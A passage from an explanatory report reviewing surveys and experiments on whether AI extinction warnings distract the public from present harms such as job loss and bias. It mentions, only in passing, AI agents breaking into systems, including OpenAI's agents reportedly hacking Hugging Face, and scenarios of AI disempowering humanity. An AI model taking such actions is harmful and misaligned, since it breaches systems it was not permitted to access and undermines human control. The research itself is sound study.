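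National totals can also hide how individuals' worries change. Both totals could rise if half the public became more worried about extinction and stopped thinking about jobs, while the other half heard about layoffs and became much more worried about jobs. Worry about extinction would have distracted the first half from jobs, but the totals would not show it. A pollster could detect this by interviewing the same people repeatedly, as the Annenberg center did, and asking about both worries each time.

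### Searches, laws, followers and grants

*Attention on Existential Risk from AI Likely Hasn't Distracted from Current Harms from AI* (2023), by the AI policy researcher Erich Grunewald, concluded that extinction risk probably had not drawn attention or resources away from present harms. Grunewald studied behaviour because people can tell a pollster that they care about algorithmic bias and then never read about it or give money to anyone working on it. He examined new policies, internet searches, the follower counts of people who campaign about present harms, and the funding of organisations that work on them.

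Governments continued to address AI's present harms in 2023. President Biden's executive order on AI, signed in October, required developers to report on their most powerful models, but it also covered discrimination, privacy and the effects on workers. In December, European legislators agreed on an AI Act with strict rules for systems used in hiring and education. However, the European Commission had proposed the Act in April 2021, well before extinction warnings were in the news, so much of it reflects earlier priorities. It might also have gone further on present harms without the competing demand for rules on powerful models.

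Searches respond faster than laws, but searches about extinction and about bias share a cause. ChatGPT's release in November 2022 made people curious about almost everything to do with AI, so both kinds of search could have risen even if one was crowding out the other. Grunewald used a causal model to separate the effects, but its estimates depend on how well it accounts for general interest in AI. If that interest is measured poorly, the model will attribute some of ChatGPT's effect to extinction warnings, and the warnings will seem to have done more to raise interest in present harms than they did.

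Follower counts and grants also have weaknesses. People rarely unfollow an account when they lose interest, so a count can keep rising while fewer followers pay attention. Foundations often commit money years ahead, so grants in 2023 partly reflect decisions made before the extinction statement. The study also covered only the first months after the statement. Its evidence is useful because it doesn't depend on the wording of survey questions, but as with the polls, there is no 2023 without the warnings to compare it with.

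### Worry and attention in research on climate change

Researchers have tested the finite pool of worry more directly on climate change, usually by checking what happened when a different crisis arrived. An early result in *Declining public concern about climate change* (2012) supported the idea. Lyle Scruggs and Salil Benegal concluded that the recession after 2008 was a major reason Americans and Europeans became less concerned about the climate. People who fear for their income might well have less worry left for a distant problem. But concern could also fall without any limit on worry, because people might resist climate policies they expect to eliminate jobs and then play down the problem.

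The COVID-19 pandemic was a harder test, because almost everyone had a frightening new problem at once. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19 on UK climate change perceptions*, surveyed 1,858 people in the United Kingdom in April 2019 and again in June 2020. They found little evidence that concern about climate change had declined, and their respondents still considered it a bigger threat than the virus. The same people answered both times, so a change in the sample can't explain the result, but something else in those 14 months could have raised climate concern and offset a drop caused by the pandemic.

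In *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry and Finite Pool of Attention hypotheses*, Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023) used surveys and Twitter posts to study worry and attention separately. They found that attention to climate change fell as attention to COVID-19 rose, but worry about climate change did not fall. People who worried more about one tended to worry more about the other. Elke Weber, the psychologist who had done much to popularise the finite pool of worry hypothesis, co-wrote the paper.

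People can worry about a risk without paying much attention to it. In a week when the news is full of rogue AI agents, Dana, the invented translator, may talk about them at dinner and never mention translation software. If YouGov called that evening and asked about job loss, Dana would still answer "very concerned". Extinction warnings could similarly draw attention away from present harms without reducing concern about them. Most of the repeated survey questions about AI could miss this change because they measure concern or expectations.

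The comparison with COVID-19 has limits. COVID-19 and climate change have different causes, so fear of one gives people little reason to fear the other. Extinction and job loss would both come from AI, so fear of one may spread to the other. But the two AI risks also compete more directly for attention, because the same regulators, reporters and committees deal with both. Extinction warnings may therefore be less likely to reduce worry about jobs than the climate studies suggest, and more likely to take up time officials would otherwise spend on present harms.

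## Experiments on whether extinction warnings reduce concern about present harms

In experiments, researchers can show extinction warnings to some people and not to others, which provides a comparison that polls lack. If people are assigned at random, the groups should differ only by chance, so a gap between their answers that is too large to be random must come from the warnings.

Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three such experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in total and published the results in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in April 2025. No other team seems to have repeated the experiments by late 2026, so most of the direct evidence on whether extinction warnings distract individuals from present harms comes from their article.

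### How the experiments worked

Participants read either no headlines or one of three sets of five headlines, each with the opening text of its story. The sets warned only about existential threats, covered only present harms, or covered only the benefits of AI. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times. This kept the tone and political slant similar, so that any differences in the answers would come from the content.

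Participants then rated statements about existential risks, present harms and benefits. The published test of the distraction hypothesis uses three ratings:

- **Capability** is how likely people think it is that AI will cause the outcome or be capable of causing it.
- **Likelihood** is how likely they think the outcome is within the next ten years.
- **Impact** is how significant they think the outcome would be if it happened.

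| | Date in 2024 | Participants | Ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 1 February | 3,000 in the US | Capability (1–5) |
| Study 2 | 21 May | 1,500 in the US, 1,500 in the UK | Likelihood and impact (1–10) |
| Study 3 | 13 June | 4,800 in the US | Capability (1–5 and 1–10), likelihood and impact (1–10) |

In Studies 1 and 2, each person rated one randomly chosen statement of each kind. In Study 3, each person rated all the statements, so its results depend less on which statement a person got. All participants came from Prolific, the opt-in panel that Rethink Priorities also used. Hoes and Gilardi balanced the samples by gender and ideology, and nobody took part twice.

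They also preregistered 69 hypotheses, meaning they recorded them before collecting the data. A p-value is the probability of getting an effect at least as large as the observed one if the headlines made no difference, and researchers usually call an effect significant when this probability is below 0.05. With 69 tests, three or four results would be significant by chance ($69 \times 0.05 = 3.45$) even if the headlines had no effect on anything. Hoes and Gilardi therefore also calculated adjusted p-values, which are higher to allow for the number of tests.

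### Why people rated present harms higher

In Study 3, participants rated existential risks well below present harms, and below AI's benefits, on both capability and likelihood. They rated all three about the same on impact. Present harms remained the main worry even among participants who had just read five headlines about extinction.

This suggests that people rank present harms first because they think them more likely, not because they think them worse. In Zhang and Dafoe's 2018 survey, respondents similarly rated a catastrophic AI failure the least likely of 13 problems but almost as important to manage as job losses. If this explanation is right, extinction gets low figures in rating polls mostly because people doubt it will happen. Telling people how terrible extinction would be should then change their ranking little, but evidence that it is likely could change it quickly.

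The ten-year limit in the likelihood question probably widened the gap, since Elsey and Moss found that more people thought AI was likely to cause extinction within 50 years than within 10.

The equal ratings for impact are hard to take literally, since few people would say that biased software is as bad as the end of humanity. The scale may explain them, because someone who gives misinformation an 8 has only two points left for extinction. People who regard extinction as science fiction may also give it a low rating to reject the premise. Dana, the invented translator, rated extinction as much more severe than job loss, but the participants as a whole did not.

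None of the three ratings measures concern directly. In a University of Zurich press release about the experiments, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi said that respondents were much more worried about present risks than about future catastrophes. That is a reasonable inference from the ratings, but people don't always worry in proportion to likelihood, as the answers to YouGov's questions about an act of God showed.

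### What the extinction headlines changed

The headlines made AI seem more capable of causing a catastrophe, raising the average rating on the five-point scale by 0.28 in Study 1 (raw and adjusted p-values both 0.00 after rounding) and by 0.25 in Study 3 (raw 0.00, adjusted 0.01). A rise of 0.25 is equivalent to one person in four moving up a point while everyone else's rating stays the same.

On the ten-point scale in Study 3, the rise was 0.31 (raw 0.04, adjusted 0.25). Relative to the length of the scale, this is smaller than a rise of 0.25 on a five-point scale, because 0.31 is about 3% of the nine steps on a ten-point scale, while 0.25 is about 6% of the four steps on a five-point scale.

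Here is what the same headlines did to ratings of present harms:

| Rating of present harms | Study | Scale | Effect | p-value | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
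| Impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.00 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

If extinction warnings distracted people from present harms, these effects should be negative. Six of the seven are positive, although most are too small to distinguish from chance. Only the increase in perceived capability in Study 1 stays significant after adjustment.

The results for capability are strong evidence against the simplest version of the finite pool of worry, in which more worry about one risk reduces worry about another by the same amount. Ratings of present harms rose by 0.18 points in Study 1 and 0.12 in Study 3 on the five-point scale, whereas under that version they would have fallen by 0.28 and 0.25.

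A higher capability rating doesn't necessarily mean more worry, though. Someone who reads that AI might end humanity may conclude that it is very powerful, and so rate it as more capable of replacing workers. This would fit another complaint *Nature*'s editors made in 2023, that talk of an all-powerful machine helps technology firms attract investment. The result counts against the claim that extinction warnings distract people from present harms, but it could reflect an inflated view of AI's power as much as concern.

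Hoes and Gilardi used factor analysis, which identifies answers that tend to go together, and found that ratings of existential risks and present harms formed two separate groups. Participants were therefore distinguishing between the two kinds of risk, not just expressing a general opinion of AI. Even so, headlines about one kind of risk moved both capability ratings in the same direction.

### The result that favours distraction

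In Study 2, people who had read the extinction headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on the ten-point scale. This was the largest effect on that scale. The p-value was below 0.005 before adjustment and 0.051 after, just above the usual cutoff.

Adjusting p-values protects against false alarms but makes real effects easier to miss. That is a sensible precaution for researchers who want to claim an effect, but Hoes and Gilardi conclude that extinction warnings do not distract people, and the adjustment makes that conclusion easier to reach. A reader who wants to avoid overlooking distraction has reason to give the raw p-value some weight, and by that measure the Study 2 result is fairly strong.

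In Study 2, people who read the headlines rated present harms 0.42 points lower for impact but 0.36 points higher for likelihood. Suppose someone who had read no headlines gave a present harm 7 on both scales, and that multiplying the two ratings gives a rough measure of how much the harm matters. The product is 49. With the Study 2 effects, it becomes $7.36 \times 6.58 \approx 48.4$. The headlines may have led people to see present harms as more likely but less serious, with little effect on how threatening they seemed overall.

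The impact rating may fall because a biased hiring program seems minor to people who have just read about human extinction. This could be the effect critics fear, since voters who consider a harm minor won't demand much action on it. But people might also think biased hiring is as bad as they did before, and rate it lower only because they now reserve the top of the scale for extinction.

Study 3 didn't reproduce the fall. The impact rating of present harms rose by 0.11, which could easily be chance. The two results differ by 0.53 points, more than chance would usually produce (p ≈ 0.01, calculated from the published figures). Half of the participants in Study 2 were British, while everyone in Study 3 was American. People in Study 3 also rated all the existential risks along with the present harms, so even the control group, who read no headlines, had several catastrophes to compare the present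 harms with. This might have lowered the control group's ratings and hidden the effect.

The Study 2 result might also have been due to chance. When researchers run dozens of tests, the most extreme result often shrinks when someone repeats the test. But the average of the two studies, with more weight on the more precise one, is still a fall of between 0.15 and 0.2 points, with a margin of error that only just reaches zero.

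The title of Hoes and Gilardi's article states without qualification that existential risk narratives "do not distract" from immediate harms. The results section more carefully reports no consistent evidence of systematic distraction. In the University of Zurich press release, Hoes said that discussing long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of present problems. That wording fits the evidence better than the title does, mainly because of the impact ratings.

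### How large an effect the experiments could have missed

An effect that isn't statistically significant may still not be zero. A 95% confidence interval shows the range of true effects that are reasonably compatible with a result. Hoes and Gilardi's article includes p-values for these effects but no intervals, so the intervals below are calculated from its rounded figures.

The calculation uses the fact that a p-value corresponds to a number of standard errors, $z$. If $\beta$ is the effect, then approximately

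$$\text{SE} = \frac{|\beta|}{z}, \qquad \text{95\% interval} = \beta \pm 1.96 \times \text{SE}.$$

On the ten-point scale in Study 3, the effect on the perceived capability of AI to cause present harms was 0.14, with a p-value of 0.27. That p-value corresponds to a $z$ of about 1.10, so the standard error is $0.14/1.10$, or about 0.127. Multiplying this by 1.96 gives a margin of 0.25, and the interval runs from −0.11 to 0.39. The other Study 3 effects on that scale work the same way:

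| Rating of present harms | Effect | Approximate 95% interval | Largest fall as a share of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | +0.14 | −0.11 to 0.39 | 1% |
| Likelihood | +0.07 | −0.18 to 0.32 | 2% |
| Impact | +0.11 | −0.18 to 0.40 | 2% |

Study 3 therefore makes it unlikely that the headlines lowered any of these ratings by more than about 0.2 points, which is a small effect for most purposes. For example, the average rating would fall by 0.18 points if 18 people in 100 lowered their rating by one point and nobody else changed theirs.

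The headlines raised AI's perceived capability for catastrophe by only 0.31 on the same scale, so a fall of 0.11 in its perceived capability for present harms would be about a third as large. The ten-point capability ratings therefore don't rule out a $b$ of about 0.35 in the formula for trends, meaning that each point added to extinction takes roughly a third of a point from present harms. The five-point ratings make a $b$ that large unlikely, because both of them rose. For impact, where the Study 2 result is in the opposite direction, a modest distraction effect remains quite possible.

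Whether an effect of this size matters depends on whether it accumulates with repeated exposure. If five headlines lowered the impact rating by 0.1 points and the effect kept adding up, 50 headlines would lower it by a full point. If the effect wore off overnight, even years of headlines would have no lasting effect. A single-session experiment can't show which is closer to the truth, and the same uncertainty applies to effects in the other direction.

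### What a single sitting leaves out

People answered right after reading the headlines, when extinction should have crowded out other thoughts most. This probably helped Hoes and Gilardi detect any immediate distraction, but the experiment can't show whether months of extinction coverage would make people slowly forget about deepfakes because the coverage never mentions them.

The participants had also already been exposed to extinction warnings, so the experiments measure the effect of a little more exposure. The Center for AI Safety had published its extinction statement eight months before Study 1, and newspapers around the world had covered it. If the publicity in 2023 had already made people care less about present harms, it would have affected the control group too, and five more headlines might have added very little.

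Critics fear that extinction stories replace stories about present harms. An editor with room for one AI story, for example, may choose one about extinction over one about wrongful arrests. Comparing people who read about extinction with a control group that read nothing doesn't quite test this concern. The closest test is to compare them with people who read about present harms. If reading about present harms makes people worry more about them, replacing those stories with extinction stories would leave worry lower than it could have been, even if extinction stories don't reduce it themselves. Hoes and Gilardi's design includes the groups needed for this comparison, but their article's argument concentrates on the effect of extinction headlines alone.

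The ratings also didn't ask participants to choose between harms. A participant could give job loss the same score before and after reading about extinction, yet stop choosing it as the government's top priority. Hoes and Gilardi collected other measures in the earlier studies, including a ranking by impact and support for a petition on responsible AI development. Those come closer to measuring priorities and behaviour, but the published test of the distraction hypothesis is based on the ratings.

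Other features of the design mainly affect how widely the results apply. Random assignment makes the comparison between groups fair even though Prolific's members are volunteers, but people who rarely go online might react differently to the same headlines. The New York Times style is also more sober than much of the debate. A video of Geoffrey Hinton warning about human extinction could be much more absorbing than five short texts, and might distract people more from present harms.

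News about AI has also changed since 2024. The participants read warnings about something that might happen one day. By autumn 2026, people were hearing such warnings alongside news of real break-ins by AI agents, so they may now react differently to the same headlines.

In one later study, people spent much longer on the arguments. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard book talk on 11 March 2026, before and after the event. The questions covered how large people thought the existential risk was, how confident they were and how much priority it deserved. None covered present harms, so the survey can't show whether people came to care less about them. A before-and-after survey with questions about job loss and misinformation would usefully complement the headline experiments, particularly if it included a second audience at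 a talk on another subject. Trippenbach and colleagues tested messages on 1,063 people, but they aimed to find out which ones mobilise the public.

A better test of distraction would follow people for longer and make them choose between AI problems. Researchers could send one group a story about extinction every week for two months, send another group stories about present harms, and send a third group no stories. A week after the last story, they could ask everyone which AI problem the government should tackle first. If the extinction group picked job loss or misinformation less often than the group sent no stories, that would be much stronger evidence of distraction than the impact result in Study 2.

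### Newsrooms, legislators and funders

Most critics of extinction warnings weren't mainly talking about what ordinary people think. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, turned the critics' case into a formal argument. According to its first premise, talk of existential risk has four effects:

- It increases hype and investment in AI.
- It lets technology executives dominate the policy debate while they argue for self-regulation.
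- It lets AI companies frame public discussion around future risks.
- It leads politicians to write laws about future AI instead of the AI that exists.

The second premise is that if these effects occur, talk of existential risk distracts from the real harms of AI today. None of the four effects is about how individuals rate job loss or misinformation, so all four could be real even if Hoes and Gilardi found no distraction in any rating.

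Swoboda and colleagues found little support for the argument. Funding for generative AI, for example, grew nearly eightfold from 2022 to reach $25.2 billion, but the release of ChatGPT explains this more simply than talk of extinction does. They accepted that technology executives are prominent in policy debates, but noted that executives in other industries have long been prominent too, and usually play risks down. Companies also had to respond to present harms. When Google's image generator produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures in 2024, the company's chief executive called them "unacceptable" and took the feature offline.

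Their evidence about legislators is less convincing. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. Swoboda and colleagues took this as a sign that politicians can deal with present harms while judging proposals about future ones critically. But legislators also spent time on the vetoed bill, and a critic could say they might otherwise have passed another law on bias or surveillance. Swoboda and colleagues also acknowledged that the UK's AI Safety Summit emphasised existential risk. They thought this natural for an international meeting about global problems, just as climate summits concentrate on warming rather than local air pollution.

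They allowed that some distraction is possible. Cleaning bias and toxic material out of training data may be a priority for someone worried about discrimination, while someone worried about extinction may think it won't help. Where two groups favour different measures, money for one may mean less for the other. (One of the paper's writers, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development. The institute has a stake in the conclusion, though readers can check the reasoning for themselves.)

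The finite pool idea is more plausible for institutions than for individuals. A person can become more worried about two things at once, but a television program has a fixed amount of airtime. Agar and Vilaça (2025), in *On Artificial Superintelligence and the Problem of Charismatic Extinction Threats*, called superintelligence a "charismatic" threat, meaning one that holds people's attention because it makes a good story. They argued that Skynet, the murderous AI of the *Terminator* films, comes up whenever journalists ask technology leaders about the future, and that it tends to crowd out serious discussion of workers losing their jobs to AI and of the environmental harm from training models.

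Agar and Vilaça offered no data on how often this happens. Their main worry was climate change, which they thought gets too little attention because it has no equivalent of Skynet. They applied the idea of a finite pool of worry to humanity as a whole as well as to individuals, and noted that new worries only displace old ones if the pool can't grow. Hoes and Gilardi's results suggest that worry about AI, at least, can grow. Interview time is more strictly limited, since a journalist who spends 15 minutes of a 20-minute interview on Skynet has only five left for other topics.

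The total amount of AI news coverage isn't fixed either. Gilardi and four colleagues, including Kasirzadeh and Anita Gohdes of the Hertie School in Berlin, analysed this coverage in a 2024 article in *Nature Human Behaviour*. According to the Hertie School's *Anita Gohdes* (2024), they found a surge in AI-related news in 2023, with 46% of articles on generative AI negative. If newspapers make room for more AI stories, those about extinction can take space from sport or foreign affairs without reducing coverage of bias. The Hertie School also reports their warning that the most prominent accounts of AI can distort what governments and researchers work on, often at the expense of marginalised groups and less publicised problems. Gilardi co-wrote this warning about institutions about six months before he published the finding about individuals. The two are compatible, because a research council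 can change its priorities without any change in public opinion.

Some critics, though not all, have changed their minds about whether extinction warnings distract from present harms. When Hoes and Gilardi's article appeared, Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist known for criticising exaggerated claims about AI, said he had been wrong about the distraction argument. He had come to that view more than a year earlier, so the experiments weren't what persuaded him. He thought the warnings had distracted neither individuals nor the campaign groups that influence policy. In his view, campaigners on present harms and campaigners on extinction had benefited from each other's efforts since President Biden's 2023 executive order, even though they were mostly unwilling to work together.

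*Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) repeated the case for putting present harms first, eight months after the experiments came out. It dismissed existential risk as speculative and called for immediate governance of job displacement, bias and concentrated computing power. It also quoted Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, who told a conference in Lisbon in November 2025 that AI was "already killing us today" through unemployment, surveillance, disinformation and the concentration of power. Surveillance and concentrated power are mostly matters for regulators and courts. Experiments with five headlines and a rating scale can't measure whether extinction warnings have weakened action on them, so researchers would need to study how those bodies used their time and budgets.

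## Experiments on which warnings persuade people

Hoes and Gilardi tested whether extinction warnings push other worries aside. Campaigners usually ask a different question, namely which warning will get people to act. A message about extinction could persuade almost everyone and leave them just as worried about their jobs, or it could persuade nobody and still draw attention away from job loss.

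### A test of 18 messages

On 20 and 21 October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 short messages about AI on 1,063 Americans to find out which would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a local representative. They wrote three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each respondent answered 15 questions. In each one, they saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling.

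This is MaxDiff, which the California pollsters also used, but with four options at a time instead of two. The simplest way to score a message is to subtract the number of times people picked it as least compelling from the number of times they picked it as most compelling, then divide by the number of times it appeared. Suppose 100 people see the same four messages and answer as follows (the numbers are invented):

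| Message about | Most compelling | Least compelling | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 40 | 15 | +0.25 |
| Children | 35 | 15 | +0.20 |
| Weapons | 15 | 25 | −0.10 |
| Extinction | 10 | 45 | −0.35 |

The scores add up to zero because every "most" comes with a "least". As in the California poll, they only compare the messages with each other, so the table would look the same even if none of the four persuaded anyone.

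In the real test, messages about jobs scored highest, followed by messages about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well. People tended to pick messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least compelling, and existential risk scored lowest.

According to the paper's abstract, existential risk came last "across all demographics", but in the detailed results it came last or second to last in most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. People that age make up roughly one in eight American adults, so the sample probably included only about 130 of them, and a difference of one or two places could be chance. However, the higher ranking fits YouGov's finding in April 2023 that adults under 30 were twice as likely as those over 65 to be concerned about AI ending humanity.

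The appeal of other themes also varied by group. People aged 65 and over who had adult children responded most strongly to messages about children and jobs, though childless people also ranked children second. Messages about weapons appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Messages about inequality did best among people aged 25 to 34, and messages about mental health did best among those aged 35 to 44.

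A theme's score can depend heavily on a single sentence. One of the mental health messages read, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore." People disliked it so much that it lowered the whole theme's average. Without it, the average would have been zero, meaning that people picked the other two messages as most and least compelling about equally often. Three badly written messages about extinction could have lowered that theme's score in a similar way, although Trippenbach and colleagues found that a message's theme generally mattered more than its style.

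The respondents were also predicting their own behaviour, and nobody had to sign anything. People in the focus groups rarely thought of the risk to their own job as a political matter. The message about jobs might therefore score highest in the test and still lead few people to write to Congress.

Two of the paper's four writers work for the Seismic Foundation and a third for Blue State, a campaign agency. They want to mobilise people over everyday harms and use the resulting public pressure to get rules, such as safety testing before release, that would also reduce catastrophic risks. They had no obvious reason to play down extinction, but they presented the test as validating their strategy, which the paper also defends on other grounds.

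### Why extinction messages might fail

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations.

**Avoiding thoughts of death.** According to terror management theory, reminders of death make people anxious, and they protect themselves by dismissing the reminder and holding more tightly to what they already believe. If so, people would at first pay attention to a message that everyone will die, but soon reject it.

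People tend to underestimate how fast something grows when it keeps doubling. A quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every year reaches 1,024 after ten years, but someone who saw it rise from 1 to 2 in the first year and expected the same increase every year would predict 11. Many extinction scenarios involve AI that speeds up its own improvement, so they may seem absurd to people who expect steady progress.

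People engage more easily with information they can relate to their own lives. Most have had a job and know a child, but nobody has experienced an AI takeover.

The test only compares themes, so it doesn't measure any of these mechanisms. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that the mechanisms operate for AI. Still, the results fit some of the explanations better than others.

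Avoidance of death looks like the weakest explanation for why extinction messages persuaded less. Messages about children did well, and focus group participants repeatedly brought up Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, two teenagers who died by suicide. The theory is mainly about a person's own death, so someone else's tragedy may not trigger the same defence. But messages about weapons of mass destruction, which could kill the reader too, also beat those about extinction. The paper cites *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, as a success in changing public opinion. Trippenbach and colleagues explain this exception by noting that millions of viewers had lived through the Second World War, an explanation that makes personal experience the deciding factor rather than the presence of death.

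The ranking is weak evidence of how people think about exponential growth. The forecasts of mass unemployment that frighten people also depend on rapid progress, but a worker can fear losing a job to software that already exists.

An explanation based on personal reference points fits the top of the ranking, where jobs and children came first, better than the middle. Mental health and inequality are closer to most people's lives than weapons of mass destruction, yet they scored lower. Extinction's position may also have a simpler explanation. People who think extinction is unlikely, as Hoes and Gilardi's participants did, have little reason to sign a petition about it.

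### What happens when a risk feels personal or real

In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) directly tested the effect of personal relevance, though not for AI risk. They built a system that helps people write a story about how a future event might affect their own life. In the first experiment, with 1,007 Americans, some participants wrote about waiting 14 months to see a medical specialist because of cuts to science funding. In the second, with 894 participants, some wrote about a cyberattack on satellites disrupting their day. The researchers compared these participants with people who read an expert-written story on the same general subject and with people who used the system to write about something unrelated.

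The effects below are in standard deviations. An effect of 0.36 would move an average person to about the 64th percentile of the comparison group.

| Effect of writing the personal story | Science funding | Satellite attacks |
|---|---|---|
| How close the risk feels, compared with reading a story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| How close it feels, compared with unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Policy attitudes, compared with reading a story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
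| Policy attitudes, compared with unrelated writing | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.67 |

The personal stories made both risks feel closer by almost the same amount, but changed opinions on policy much more for satellites. Ashkinaze and colleagues had expected this because satellite security is less politically divisive. They also changed the policy questions between the experiments, which could explain part of the difference. Making extinction feel personal might therefore do little to increase support for AI regulation if the subject has become partisan, as polls in autumn 2026 suggest.

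A risk may also need to seem possible before people can imagine it affecting them. In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious ran dial tests, in which people turn a dial as they listen to a script to show how they feel about each part, with focus groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. According to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), the first script relied on warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

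For the second round, Engagious replaced the executives with an account of how OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face. Most participants hadn't heard of the incident, and many were horrified. They no longer saw catastrophic risks as implausible scaremongering.

This suggests that a real incident can persuade people when the word of an expert or executive can't. The evidence is only suggestive because Engagious gives no sample sizes or scores. It also changed other parts of the script, such as replacing a complaint that AI makes people dumber with one that AI is dehumanising. The new script included an admission that the risk sounded like science fiction, and participants responded by mentioning *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *The Terminator*. Trippenbach and colleagues had worried that such films make an AI takeover seem like mere entertainment, but the films may have given these participants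 a useful reference point.

Extinction may be at a further disadvantage because it has no single victim to picture, as a story about one boy and a chatbot does. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes an experiment in which 1,794 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia read a story about harm from AI. All the stories raised concern, but those about an identifiable person raised it more than those that gave statistics, because participants found the individual stories more vivid.

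### Studies in which warnings changed minds

Extinction's poor result in the MaxDiff test doesn't mean that people ignore the subject. *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?* describes an experiment that Johanna ran with 1,200 Americans for a master's degree at the University of Oxford. Johanna randomly assigned them to a control group or to one of three articles. All three explained that future AI could cause a catastrophe, either because bad actors misuse it or because it gets out of control. One was frightening, one stressed promising ways to reduce the risk, and one moved from fear to hope.

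The frightening article raised perceived risk the most. Among its readers, 9% rated existential risk a 7 on a scale from 1 ("extremely low") to 7 ("extremely high"), compared with 2% of the control group. If the four groups were about equal in size, that is roughly 27 people instead of 6, a difference too large to attribute to chance. The article's readers were also a third as likely as the control group to answer 1.

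The best tone depended on the goal. All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI. Average support was highest after the hopeful article, but the differences between the articles were not significant. Participants found the hopeful article more credible than the frightening one, and it made them more confident that regulation would work. Support for a six-month pause in some AI development rose most after the frightening article. The hopeful and frightening articles both made people say they were more likely to read or talk about the risks, but these effects were small.

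Johanna advises caution because the study tested many outcomes without firm hypotheses. It also used only one article for each tone, so the articles may have differed in ways other than how frightening they were. Still, it had a control group and random assignment, so it is decent evidence that reading about catastrophic AI can change what people believe and which policies they support.

A 2025 experiment in *Science Communication* found larger effects, but it didn't really test extinction warnings. In May 2024, American respondents read either only a definition of AI (1,330 people), an article on its benefits (829) or an article on its risks (877). The articles were about 400 words each and covered the same subjects, including health care and education. The one on risks dealt with serious errors, unfeeling robots, surveillance, and students who never learn to write.

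Respondents then rated AI's likely effect on five areas of life, including jobs, on a seven-point scale. The article on risks lowered the average rating by 0.80 points, while the article on benefits raised it by 0.40. The article on risks also reduced support for developing AI further by 0.67 points and increased support for federal regulation by 0.21. The researchers removed readers who spent less than 30 seconds on their article, but the control group had no article, so the groups may have differed in patience as well as in what they read.

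The result shows that a short article about mostly everyday harms can shift opinion considerably. A one-sentence negative message had far less effect in a 2021 experiment by Bingaman and colleagues. The sentence ended with the possibility that AI "could spell the end of humanity". Among people who received it, 55% supported developing AI, compared with 58% of those who received no message.

Two 2026 studies measured the same people's views before and after a longer warning. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) mainly studied whether describing AI in human terms changes opinions of it. To check that reading could change opinions at all, they also gave 97 people a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks and major social harms.

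After reading a packet about AI catastrophe, people thought worse of AI's effect on society and had less confidence in safety testing. Using Bayes factors, Hou and colleagues found that the data on AI's effect on society were about 147,000 times more likely if views had changed than if they hadn't. The data on whether AI would replace human workers were seven times more likely if views hadn't changed. The results on losing control of AI were inconclusive, which is surprising given the packet's subject. Participants answered different questions about control before and after reading, which may have hidden a shift.

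The other before-and-after study comes from the Harvard book talk. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned Soares for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments. The audience asked questions at the end.

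*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports the results of surveys taken before and after an event attended by about 180 people, 89 of whom completed both. Their average estimate of the chance that AI will cause extinction or permanently disempower humanity, assuming companies proceed largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89, 29 raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 didn't change it. The increase was largest among newcomers, averaging 12 points for the 15 people who had heard a little about the subject, compared with 3 points for the 32 who had heard a great deal. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it. The share of the whole group who strongly agreed that reducing extinction risk should be a global priority rose from 73% to 85%.

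The book's title is the phrase that Trippenbach and colleagues gave as an example of a message most people would dismiss. This audience didn't dismiss it, but anyone put off by the title probably didn't attend. The attendees already thought extinction or disempowerment was about as likely as not before Soares spoke. The study had no control group, and people who have just listened to a speaker for an hour may feel some pressure to agree, even in an anonymous survey. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and they may have been less impressed. Soares and Kestin also wrote the paper, so they were evaluating their own event.

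In a survey by AI Impacts, about 570 people read arguments about AI risk. Without counterarguments, they were slightly more likely to raise their estimate of existential risk than to lower it, and the average increase was 1.3%, according to PulseAugur's *AI Impacts survey finds arguments on AI risk sway public opinion slightly*. When they also saw counterarguments, more people lowered their estimate than raised it. The Harvard audience heard counterarguments too, but Soares was there to answer them.

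### How both sets of results can be true

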